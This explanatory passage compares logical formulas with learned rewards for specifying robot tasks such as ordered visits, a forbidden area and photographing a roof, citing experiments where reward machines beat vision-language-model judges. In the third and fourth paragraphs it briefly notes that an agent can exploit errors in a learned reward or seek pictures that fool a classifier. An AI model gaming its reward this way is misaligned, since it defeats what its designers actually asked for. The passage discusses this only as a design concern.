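A formula works better than a learned reward when the order of events matters or when something must never happen. A learned reward that depends only on the robot's position has the same limits as a hand-written one, so it can't make the corridor robot visit A and then B. A reward model that sees the whole run could learn the order, but only from examples. If one clip in 200 shows the robot touching the building, 300 pairwise comparisons will contain about three such clips, which give the model little evidence about where the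 forbidden area begins. The formula "always not O" applies to every run, including kinds that nobody has seen before.

An agent can exploit errors in a learned reward, and it can also exploit a formula that relies on a classifier that mistakes a shed for a roof. But the formula at least confines such errors to its predicates, where the designer can measure them one at a time.

Parac and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence. Two of their comparison methods used the same vision-language model to judge the whole task, either by estimating progress or by deciding whether the robot had finished. The reward machines outperformed both on all 12 tasks. On "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", the success rates were 100 per cent for the reward machine and 31 and 14 per cent for the other two. This supports splitting a task into predicates and a separate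 memory, but it doesn't show how rewards learned from people's preferences would have performed.

A formula is therefore the better choice for deliveries, patrols and assembly work, where sensors can report each stage reliably. Learned preferences suit goals such as a natural gait or a comfortable ride, where people can judge the result but can't write a test for it. The photograph task needs both. The designer could train a classifier on the owner's judgments of pictures, use "good picture of the roof" as a predicate, and have the formula specify the order of the goals and the ban on O. Someone would still have to decide how good a picture must be to count, and the agent could still look for pictures that fool the classifier.

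Some researchers also want to use logical specifications for more general AI systems. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues argue that formal languages are well suited to training general agents because they are unambiguous and a program can track progress exactly. Their agents worked in small grid worlds where the simulator supplied every predicate. Roy and Huang point to recent uses of temporal logic in verifying machine-learning systems and in frameworks for AI agents, but their experiments used at most three predicates at a time.
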